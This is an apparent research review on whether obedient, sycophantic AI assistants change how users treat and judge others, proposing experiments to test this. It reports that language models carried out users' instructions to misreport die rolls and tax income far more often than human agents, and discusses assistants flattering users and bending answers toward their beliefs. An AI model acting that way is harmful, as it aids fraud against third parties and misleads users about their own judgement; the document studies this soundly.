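People who use an assistant may carry the tone they take with it into what they write to other people. In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) recruited 200 Americans who supervise others at work. Participants used GPT-4o to draft a public statement about a toy that had made children ill, and then to get advice on an ethical dilemma. The researchers told them to praise the model's answers, blame it, express anger or stay neutral.

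Participants then replied to Jamie, an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a critical product test. They had to write this email themselves. To check, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious", and they excluded 19 replies that contained it. Raters scored the remaining 151 emails from 1 to 5 for negative emotion. The average was 2.21 among people who had blamed the model and 1.38 among those who had praised it. The blame group's emails were also more hostile, at 2.08 against 1.21.

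Bernays and colleagues report this difference only between blame and praise, so blaming the model may have made people harsher, or praising it may have made them gentler. Power is a poor explanation either way, because every group gave instructions to the same model and wrote to a subordinate. The researchers varied the user's tone, not the model's deference. Habit is a more plausible explanation, because someone who has just told ChatGPT to be ashamed of its work can more easily write the same thing to Jamie. Blaming the model for several minutes could also have put people in a bad mood.

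Gu, Chen and colleagues, in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, suggest that habits people learn with AI could build up over months of use and spread into how they talk to and judge other people, which they call "norm leakage". For example, an assistant will shorten an email whether a café owner types "shorter" or asks nicely, so she may stop asking nicely, first with the assistant and eventually with her barista.

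Gu and colleagues think sycophancy would make this worse. Users of a flattering assistant are rewarded for curt orders and never have to apologize or explain themselves. Some might come to expect other people to be highly capable but have no wishes of their own, and become frustrated when people resist. Users could acquire this expectation through repetition without feeling powerful, even though a boss who had it would seem corrupted by power.

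Gu and colleagues call this a hypothesis. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments, and they say it is unclear how long the effects last or how large they are outside the laboratory. They add that researchers have not yet tested whether highly deferential systems produce stronger effects. Some people may practise patience with an AI. Messaging apps were also making people brief long before chatbots existed. One four-week study linked heavier AI use to less socialising, but it had no group that went without AI.

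Some of the experiments they cite also involve an AI that was unfair or refused to cooperate, which is nearly the opposite of deference. The participants in Tey and colleagues' experiments were more demanding with the AI but no less polite, whereas the hypothesis assumes that people become less polite with it.

Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, are more sceptical. They reviewed research on people who insult assistants such as Alexa and found little evidence that this behaviour carries over to real life. In one study they describe, people who abused robots were also more abusive in their tweets generally, which the researchers attributed to antisocial personalities. If a café owner swears at both her assistant and her barista, her personality may explain both. Personality can't easily explain the results of Tey and Bernays and their colleagues, because they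 assigned people to groups at random, but they measured behaviour only minutes after people had used the AI.

### Dealing with people through an assistant

A user who never changes how she treats people face to face might still do things through an assistant that she would not do in person. Gratch and Fast base this concern on research about human go-betweens. People who act through someone else tend to show less kindness to those affected, receive less blame and expect less retaliation, even while they believe they are acting ethically. Personalised assistants could extend these effects to ordinary users.

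Suppose the café owner tells an agent to get the lowest price from her cleaner. She doesn't see the cleaner's face or hear about the cleaner's rent. Psychologists use the term moral distance for the weaker sense of responsibility that comes from being further from an act or its victim. She needs an obedient agent to get that distance, but she doesn't need to feel powerful, and she may even feel that the haggling has little to do with her.

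Teammates usually call out one another's misconduct, but this check weakens when people deal with each other through virtual assistants, according to *How AI Will Change the Workplace* (2023), an article from USC ICT, a research institute at the University of Southern California.

Mell, Lucas and colleagues ran three studies of when people approve of deception in negotiations, including those in which an agent represents them. USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020) reports that even ten minutes of a bad negotiation could make people more willing to deceive.

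The Psychologist describes an experiment in which people bargained with a bot that was nice or nasty, and either competitive or fair and consensus-seeking. None of the bots used deception. People became more willing to deceive in future after facing a competitive bot and less willing after facing a fair one, but whether the bot was nice made no difference. As with the always-cooperating program in the prisoner's dilemma, people behaved better after dealing with a more accommodating partner. If getting one's way had the effects of power, one would expect the opposite.

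### Delegated cheating

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In the simplest task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if reported as all sixes.

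Some of the 597 people in the first study reported the rolls themselves. The others used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report for them.

| Who reported the rolls | How a participant could cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter a false number | About 95% |
| A program following the participant's rules | State which false number to report for each roll | About 75% |
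| A program trained on examples | Choose examples with inflated reports | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

The program followed instructions whether people gave it rules, examples or a goal, so its obedience can't explain why honesty fell from 75 to 15 per cent. People were more honest when they had more precise control, and cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without spelling it out. This fits moral distance much better than power. In *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan compares delegation to "having a buffer that lowers your own moral accountability".

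The figure for the dial probably exaggerates how many people set out to cheat. The dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only one as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been classed as honest 14 per cent of the time. The main findings held when the researchers instead compared the numbers reported, so the dial's design does not fully explain them.

The drop from 95 to 75 per cent is harder to explain. Köbis and colleagues had not expected it, because someone who writes a rule for cheating has to state the lie openly. Perhaps commanding a machine made people feel powerful and so less bound by rules. But people may also feel less guilty about writing one set of rules than about telling up to ten separate lies. The researchers asked about many moral emotions at the end and found no clear pattern.

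People can behave worse around a machine even when they aren't commanding it, and commanding one doesn't always make them selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites research by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. In the paper's own experiment, groups played a game in which they had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss, and people who delegated their choices to artificial agents acted more generously. One possible reason is that they had to commit to a plan before anyone else's selfishness could provoke them.

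Köbis and colleagues also tested ordinary written instructions, which are closer to how people use assistants today. They asked 390 people to write instructions for both a human agent and a machine agent. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from humans.

In a version about tax, participants earned money on a sorting task and owed the Red Cross 35 per cent of the income they declared. They wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and humans to declare 85.0 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference. The effect on what people ask for seems to be slight, if commanding a machine does make them feel free to break rules. The effect might grow once people learn how readily machines comply.

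The agents differed far more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing lost them money. The language models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. The four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. A warning about fairness did little to stop most of them. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions worked best.

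An obedient assistant can therefore do harm without changing how its user thinks. Suppose 100 café owners want to hide some of their takings from the tax office. If 40 of them would get help by asking an employee, but 60 would get it by asking an AI assistant, using assistants would lead to 20 more false tax returns, even though none of the owners had become less honest. An employee's refusal might also make an owner reconsider.

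## Experiments that could settle the question

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have varied how deferential an AI assistant is, measured how powerful its users felt, and then tested how they thought about other people. Some studies have done part of this. Frank and Otterbring measured felt power, but their participants only imagined the assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much the assistant agreed with users and tested perspective-taking, without reporting how powerful anyone felt. Becker and colleagues varied something close to obedience. In one of their experiments, 191 people supervised an AI subordinate that was either cooperative or resistant, then rated its work and how much they trusted it, but not their own sense of power.

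Gu and colleagues have proposed comparing models tuned for maximum deference with models that are polite but not subservient. This could show whether deference changes people, but not why, because a model tuned for deference probably obeys, agrees and flatters more at the same time.

### Varying obedience and agreement separately

An experiment could have participants spend 20 minutes planning the opening of an imaginary café with an assistant. They would choose one of three opening plans and give eight orders to change a flyer. For half the participants, the assistant would make every change immediately. For the other half, it would object to three of the orders, saying that the template is supposed to stay fixed, and make each of those changes when the participant repeated the order. Because the objection doesn't criticise the participant's judgement, the experiment would vary obedience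 without varying agreement.

The assistant also tells half of each group that they have chosen the right plan, and the other half that it isn't sure they have. Everyone then reads the same four facts about the plan, two in favour and two against. Everyone also gets the same compliment and bonus, and chooses orders from the same menu so that the finished flyers are about equally good. Objections take time, so the version that complies needs a short delay before each reply.

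The table gives invented results for the weight on a stranger's advice.

| | Endorses the plan | Questions the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Complies at once | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Objects first | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The effect of obedience is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row, or 0.21 − 0.27 = −0.06. The effect of agreement is the average of the left column minus the average of the right column, or 0.23 − 0.25 = −0.02. In this example, being obeyed would matter three times as much as being agreed with.

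Existing experiments could not separate these effects. The resistant version of Charlie acted entitled, made little effort and sent emotionally erratic messages, so anyone who felt less powerful with it might just have been annoyed. Cheng and colleagues told their agreeable model to say that the user had behaved reasonably, but did not specify its arguments. Agreement and evidence therefore varied together. This is a problem because one-sided facts were the main cause of greater certainty in the experiment Hedrih describes.

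Even when the facts are identical, "you chose the right plan" is evidence to someone who thinks the assistant knows about cafés. The most informative tests are therefore about subjects the assistant never discussed.

In a project under way at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo adjust two kinds of sycophancy in an AI's answers. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes the first, numerical sycophancy, as moving an answer towards the user's belief, and the second, verbal sycophancy, as flattery and reassurance. If a café owner expects 200 customers and an honest model would predict 140, a model that moves halfway towards her belief would answer 170, and it could give that answer warmly or coldly.

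The MIT researchers plan to benchmark the leading models, measure how far people's opinions shift at different levels of sycophancy, and then test the quality of their decisions. They haven't published any results yet. The project concerns advice on economically important decisions, and LaMontagne doesn't mention measuring how powerful users feel or varying how obedient the assistant is. With both added, the project could cover much of the experiment proposed here for fairly little extra work.

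Researchers now have most of the software they need for these experiments. Becker and colleagues built ResearchChatAI, a free tool that puts a customised AI agent inside an ordinary online survey, assigns people to different versions and records what they type. It can also delay replies. In one experiment with 191 people, the researchers paid 34 cents in model fees for 1,066 messages.

Keeping an agent in character is harder. Becker and colleagues warn that models tend to slip back into being polite and helpful, particularly when participants do something unexpected, such as asking for a joke. They recommend detailed instructions, many sample replies and pilot tests. Researchers could use fixed sentences for the few moments that matter most here, such as the objections and the verdict on the plan.

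### People to compare with

The four versions of the assistant need comparison groups. In one group, participants would give no orders. Each would choose an opening plan, then read everything the assistant wrote to another participant who chose the same plan, including the facts, the compliment and the verdict on the plan. If these readers become as sure of themselves as the people who gave orders, then giving orders isn't what causes the change.

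Another group would direct a human subordinate. Fast and Schroeder's *Power and decision making* left open whether power over an AI has the same consequences as power over people, and this comparison would address that question. The subordinate could be a paid worker who sends the same prepared replies as the assistant and whose bonus depends on the participant's rating. The participant would then control something another person values, which is power by the strict definition.

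Becker and colleagues tried to give Charlie a stake too. They told participants that it would be "happiest" with the top rating and would earn up to 25 cents, then spent its total earnings of $37.75 on a prompt engineer to improve it. This was honest, but probably few participants believed that Charlie needed the money the way a worker does.

Using real workers also avoids deception. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues had 492 students exchange personal answers with a partner for 15 minutes. Either people or a language model had written the partner's answers in advance, and the researchers separately varied whether students thought the partner was human. When the questions were emotional, students who thought their partner was human felt closer to the AI than to real people. Students who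 were told their partner was an AI felt less close and wrote shorter replies.

That design is a good way to separate what a partner writes from what people believe about the partner, but it required misleading some students, whom the researchers debriefed afterwards. The shorter replies also suggest that participants might put less effort into directing an AI than a person. A difference between the groups might then come from effort instead of power, so researchers should record how much people write and how long they spend.

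A last group would plan the café alone, a comparison that the experiments by Tey and colleagues lacked.

### Measures

The ordinary Personal Sense of Power Scale would measure felt power better than Frank and Otterbring's version about AI, which partly measures whether the assistant obeyed. Asking about power might remind participants of it, and in one experiment by Fast and colleagues, power was linked to overconfidence only when people had it in mind. Half the participants could therefore fill in the scale before the other tests and half after them.

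The study should also measure the sense of agency, which is the feeling of having caused something to happen. *Sense of Agency During Group Control* reports four experiments in which people made virtual characters clap or streetlamps turn on. The more followers responded to a command, the more agency people reported. In the fourth experiment, the reported agency seemed to depend mainly on the share of followers that responded. Since people have no social power over streetlamps, an assistant that objects to three out of eight orders might lower users' sense of agency without changing how influential they feel.

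Experiments need to measure perspective-taking with tasks that have right answers, because asking people whether they consider others' views mostly measures how they like to see themselves. Participants could watch a short video in which a real café worker talks about a change to her shifts, then predict how she rated her own annoyance from 1 to 7. If she answered 6, a participant who predicts 3 is off by 3 points. If that participant would have rated their own annoyance at 2 in her place, the prediction is three quarters of the way from her answer to theirs, since (6 − 3) ÷ (6 − 2) = 0.75. Averaged over many questions, this fraction would help distinguish people who assume that others resemble them from people who guess carelessly.

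Paying a random half of participants for accuracy would help separate ability from effort. If users of an obedient assistant do worse only when they aren't paid for accuracy, they can still see the worker's point of view but aren't making the effort. The restaurant-message task from 2006 also has a right answer, but its result failed to replicate in Many Labs 3, so a new study shouldn't depend on it.

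To measure overconfidence, researchers could ask participants for 90 per cent ranges for ten quantities unrelated to cafés, such as the length of a river. The number game used by Batista and Griffiths would also be useful because it records both whether people find the rule and how sure they are, and their whole study took the median participant only 5.4 minutes. The computer would choose the sequences at random, so no assistant could select the evidence.

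Bets would discourage participants from exaggerating their confidence. A participant states her chance of being right about an answer, and the computer draws a number from 0 to 100. If the number is below her stated chance, she wins a prize only if her answer is right. If it is above, she enters a lottery for the same prize, and the number is her percentage chance of winning. Suppose she believes her chance is 60 per cent but states 80. If the computer draws 70, she has to rely on her own answer, although the lottery would have given her a 70 per cent chance. Both options are gambles for the same prize, so a taste for gambling gives her no reason to overstate her confidence.

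The last measure is how much weight participants give to a human stranger's advice about the amount of money in a jar of coins. The advice should be a real guess by an earlier participant. Calculating the weight involves dividing by the gap between the advice and the participant's first estimate, so a tiny gap can produce absurd results. Researchers should therefore choose guesses that differ from that estimate by at least a tenth. For other jars, the assistant could give the advice. A person who feels powerful should discount both advisers, while a person who depends on the assistant should discount only the stranger, if anyone.

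### How many people the experiment needs

For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of people in each group is roughly

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. Because estimates vary by chance, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that mark for four in five experiments to pass it. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

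| Effect size (d) | An earlier result of this size | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | The restaurant message in 2006 | 27 |
| 0.45 | Use of advice after recalling power or powerlessness | 78 |
| 0.24 | Harsher ratings after working with a supposed AI | 273 |
| 0.10 | The top of the interval in Many Labs 3 | 1,570 |

It would be a mistake to plan the sample size for an effect of d = 0.77, because if the true effect were 0.24, a study with 27 people per group would detect it only about one time in seven. A significant result in the right direction would also require an observed d of about 0.55 or more, over twice the true effect.

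About 550 people spread over the four versions are enough to detect an overall effect of obedience of d = 0.24. Researchers would need around 2,200 to test whether obedience matters more when the assistant also agrees, if its effects with and without agreement differ by 0.24.

A reasonable sample would be about 430 people in each of the seven groups, or about 3,000 in total. At $12 an hour, the median rate Ibrahim and colleagues paid, a 40-minute session would cost $8 per person, or about $24,000 in total, not including pay for the human subordinates.

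### Changing the feeling of power directly

A mediation analysis could not prove that feeling powerful made users take less advice, because researchers would randomly assign the assistants but not the feeling. Measuring how powerful users feel before measuring how much advice they take would rule out the possibility that ignoring advice made them feel powerful. It would not rule out a third cause, such as good mood, that affects both the feeling and the use of advice.

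Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely. People's satisfaction with their social lives after one week statistically accounted for some of the later drop in loneliness. But something else, such as better sleep, might have raised satisfaction and reduced loneliness, and the researchers rightly call this analysis exploratory.

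Researchers can solve this problem by changing participants' sense of power separately from the assistant's obedience. After the session with the assistant, they could tell a random third of participants that they will decide another participant's bonus, tell a third that another participant will decide theirs, and tell the rest nothing. If obedience affects users by making them feel powerful, telling them that someone else will decide their bonus should remove most of the effect. The effect should remain if it comes from habit or from the facts the assistant provided.

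Earlier research offers several ways to manipulate power in an experiment. In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) describes a laboratory game in which people could pay to control a partner's outcome, and many valued the control for its own sake. A test of power's effects would have to assign control at random, because people who buy it may differ from those who don't. Medical Xpress (2013) describes an experiment in which students became either managers or assistants in a mock hiring task. Carrier Management (2018) reports that Trevor Foulk and his team manipulated feelings of power outside the laboratory, in 108 managers and leaders from various industries.

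These methods also have side effects. Controlling a bonus can cheer people up, and losing control of it can worry them. Researchers should therefore use at least two methods with different side effects and measure mood and self-esteem each time.

Researchers could then estimate how much of the assistant's effect power explains. Suppose control over a bonus raises felt power by 1 standard deviation and lowers the weight people give to advice by 0.05. If the obedient assistant raises felt power by 0.4 standard deviations, that increase should lower the weight by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. If the weight falls by 0.06, the remaining 0.04, two thirds of the drop, has some other cause. The calculation assumes that felt power has the same effect whether it comes from a bonus or an assistant, which is uncertain.

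### Several weeks at work

A 20-minute session can't show what happens to someone who gives an assistant orders every day. A longer study could give people one of three assistants to use at work for four weeks: an ordinary one, a deferential one, or one that questions some of their plans and orders.

The ordinary assistant may be too similar to the deferential one. In the opinion discussions run by Naveed and Fain, participants rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful than the ordinary version and both sycophantic ones. Researchers should run pilot tests to check that the questioning assistant seems as respectful as the others. Otherwise the study would vary respect, which is part of status, along with deference.

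The closest model is the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which each conversation had between 7 and 20 turns. About 16 per cent of the people with an AI failed to complete all 12 conversations, while 10 per cent of those without one failed to complete the two surveys. Dropout did not differ significantly between the three AI versions. It might at work, where an assistant that keeps objecting is a nuisance. If impatient people stop using it, those who remain will look like better listeners even if using it has not changed them.

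Researchers can reduce this problem by having everyone use the same neutral assistant for the first few days, so that the least committed leave before random assignment. They should also keep surveying people who stop using their assistant, and analyse everyone in their originally assigned group. If 16 per cent still drop out of the study, it has to start with about 325 people per group to end with the 273 it needs.

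Zhao and colleagues also tried to keep their groups comparable by asking even the control group to give up AI for a day. But 76 per cent of the two-week group and only 66 per cent of the control group answered the follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment, so those later results deserve some caution.

Participants may also use other AI. For example, someone whose study assistant keeps asking awkward questions can open ChatGPT in another tab. Zhao and colleagues blocked more than thirty assistants, required participants to use Chrome as their main browser and paid them $40 a week to abstain. A workplace study could block other assistants too, and ask participants every day about AI use on their phones, where they may still have access.

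The study doesn't need a group that gives up AI altogether, because such a group would differ from the others in more than how much deference it received. Two weeks without AI led people to have more in-person contact, and some described asking friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. A group without AI would therefore get more practice at dealing with people, regardless of any change in their sense of power.

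One follow-up result fits poorly with the power hypothesis. Two weeks after the experiment, people who had given up AI for longer reported feeling more competent and more autonomous than the control group, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. If assistants make people feel powerful, one might expect the reverse. But feeling competent or autonomous is not the same as feeling able to influence others, and the difference appeared only in the follow-up.

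The final tests should involve each participant's real colleagues. Before and after the four weeks, four of them could rate how well the participant listens and takes advice, without knowing which assistant the participant has. They could also report how heavy their workload was that week, and the participant could try to predict their answers. Participants should come from different workplaces, because two people in one office may compare assistants.

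Having several colleagues rate each participant is worthwhile because a single rating is unreliable. If 30 per cent of the variation in one colleague's ratings reflects how the participant behaves, averaging four independent ratings raises this to about 63 per cent. A true effect of 0.24 would then appear as 0.24 × √0.63, or about 0.19, and the study would need about 430 people per group. With only one rating per participant, it would need about 910 per group.

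The assistant must stay the same for four weeks. Companies don't always announce changes to commercial models, so Becker and colleagues recommend running an open model on the researchers' own servers when stability matters. They also advise publishing the full instructions and settings, because nobody could repeat the study without them.

### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what the experiments should find if a single explanation accounts for everything. In reality, several may be partly right.

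| Test | Power | Selective evidence | Raised self-esteem | Habit | Dependence on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect when every version gives the same facts | Remains | Disappears | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Complying instead of objecting, with agreement constant | Clear effect | No effect | Little effect | Effect mainly on tone | Effect only if people use it more |
| People who read the text but give no orders | Change less | Change equally if the facts are one-sided | Change equally | Don't change | Change less |
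| Confidence on unrelated questions | Rises | Unchanged | Rises | Unchanged | Falls without the assistant |
| Weight on a stranger's advice | Falls | Falls on the topic discussed | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged or rises |
| Weight on the assistant's advice | Falls | Rises if it seems impartial | Falls | Unchanged | Rises |
| When the effect appears | Within minutes | Within minutes | Within minutes | With repetition | Over weeks |

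The explanations based on power and self-esteem predict the most similar results. The readers and the comparison between complying and objecting should distinguish them, but obedience might also raise self-esteem. An extra group could receive honest good news about a quiz score and give no orders. If these people become as dismissive of advice as the users of the obedient assistant, self-esteem would be enough to explain the result.

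The effect of habit is easier to isolate. Half the users of an obedient assistant could give it one-word orders, while the other half write full, courteous sentences. The assistant would obey both groups equally. If only the first group is then curt with a colleague, the cause is probably the habit of giving curt orders.

Testing participants both with and without the assistant should distinguish feeling powerful from depending on the assistant. Without it, a café owner who feels powerful would be as confident as ever in a meeting with her accountant, while one who depends on it would want to postpone the meeting until she could ask it for help.

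### When no effect would count against power

A small study can easily miss a real effect, so a non-significant result does not by itself show that there is none. With an equivalence test, researchers can test whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. They set a limit in advance, such as a d of 0.2 in either direction, and then check whether the 90 per cent confidence interval around their estimate lies entirely within it. This corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level.

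If the true effect is zero, a study needs about 428 people per group (17.1 ÷ 0.2²) to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out effects of 0.2 or more. With 430 per group and an estimate of 0.03, the interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.14, which would rule out effects that large. With 50 per group, the interval around the same estimate would run from −0.30 to 0.36, so an effect of 0.2 in either direction would still be possible.

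A limit of 0.2 may still be too generous to the hypothesis's critics. Suppose an obedient assistant raises felt power by 0.4 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of felt power lowers the use of advice by 0.2 standard deviations. The overall effect would be 0.08, and detecting it would take about 2,450 people per group. It would also hardly matter for any one decision. Based on the spread of scores in the third study by See and colleagues, it would lower the weight on advice by about 0.016. If the café owner expects 200 customers and her friend expects 120, her final estimate would change by about one customer.

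Testing the two steps of the hypothesis separately is therefore more practical. Detecting a difference of 0.4 in felt power takes only about 100 people per group. If obedience did not change felt power by more than the limit, even after several weeks, the hypothesis would fail at its first step, and any changes in users' thinking would need another explanation.

Suppose an obedient assistant made people feel more powerful but changed their thinking by no more than the limit. If people who controlled a human worker's bonus became more overconfident and took less advice, that would be strong evidence that power over a machine lacks the effects of power over a person. If their thinking didn't change either, that would be evidence against the broader claim about power or a sign that the tests were too insensitive, and it wouldn't show whether the two kinds of power differ.

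### The ethics of flattering people on purpose

These experiments would expose some people to an assistant that the researchers suspect makes users worse at judging themselves and others. The café task carries little risk because nobody acts on the plan. The workplace study is riskier because someone might sign a lease or discipline an employee after the assistant endorses the idea.

Ibrahim and colleagues had approval from Stanford's ethics board and their participants' informed consent, and they deliberately chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm. That made the test more realistic, but participants who received three weeks of agreement ended up less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group. A workplace study should exclude medical, legal and personal crises, screen out especially vulnerable people, and stop if harm reaches a preset level.

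Researchers could also keep the deferential assistant no more flattering than products people already use, so that anyone who uses those products would face little extra risk. This limit weakens the experiment, because a version close to the ordinary assistant may have no detectable effect.

Telling participants the truth after the study may not undo the harm. A warning banner did little to change how right people felt after discussing a quarrel with an agreeable AI, and an explanation at the end of a four-week study might not do much better. Giving participants a balanced second opinion on every important plan the assistant endorsed, before they act on it, would be more useful. Those opinions would come from outside the study's assistant and might reduce the effect the researchers are trying to measure, but participants should not have to make a bad business decision for a cleaner result.
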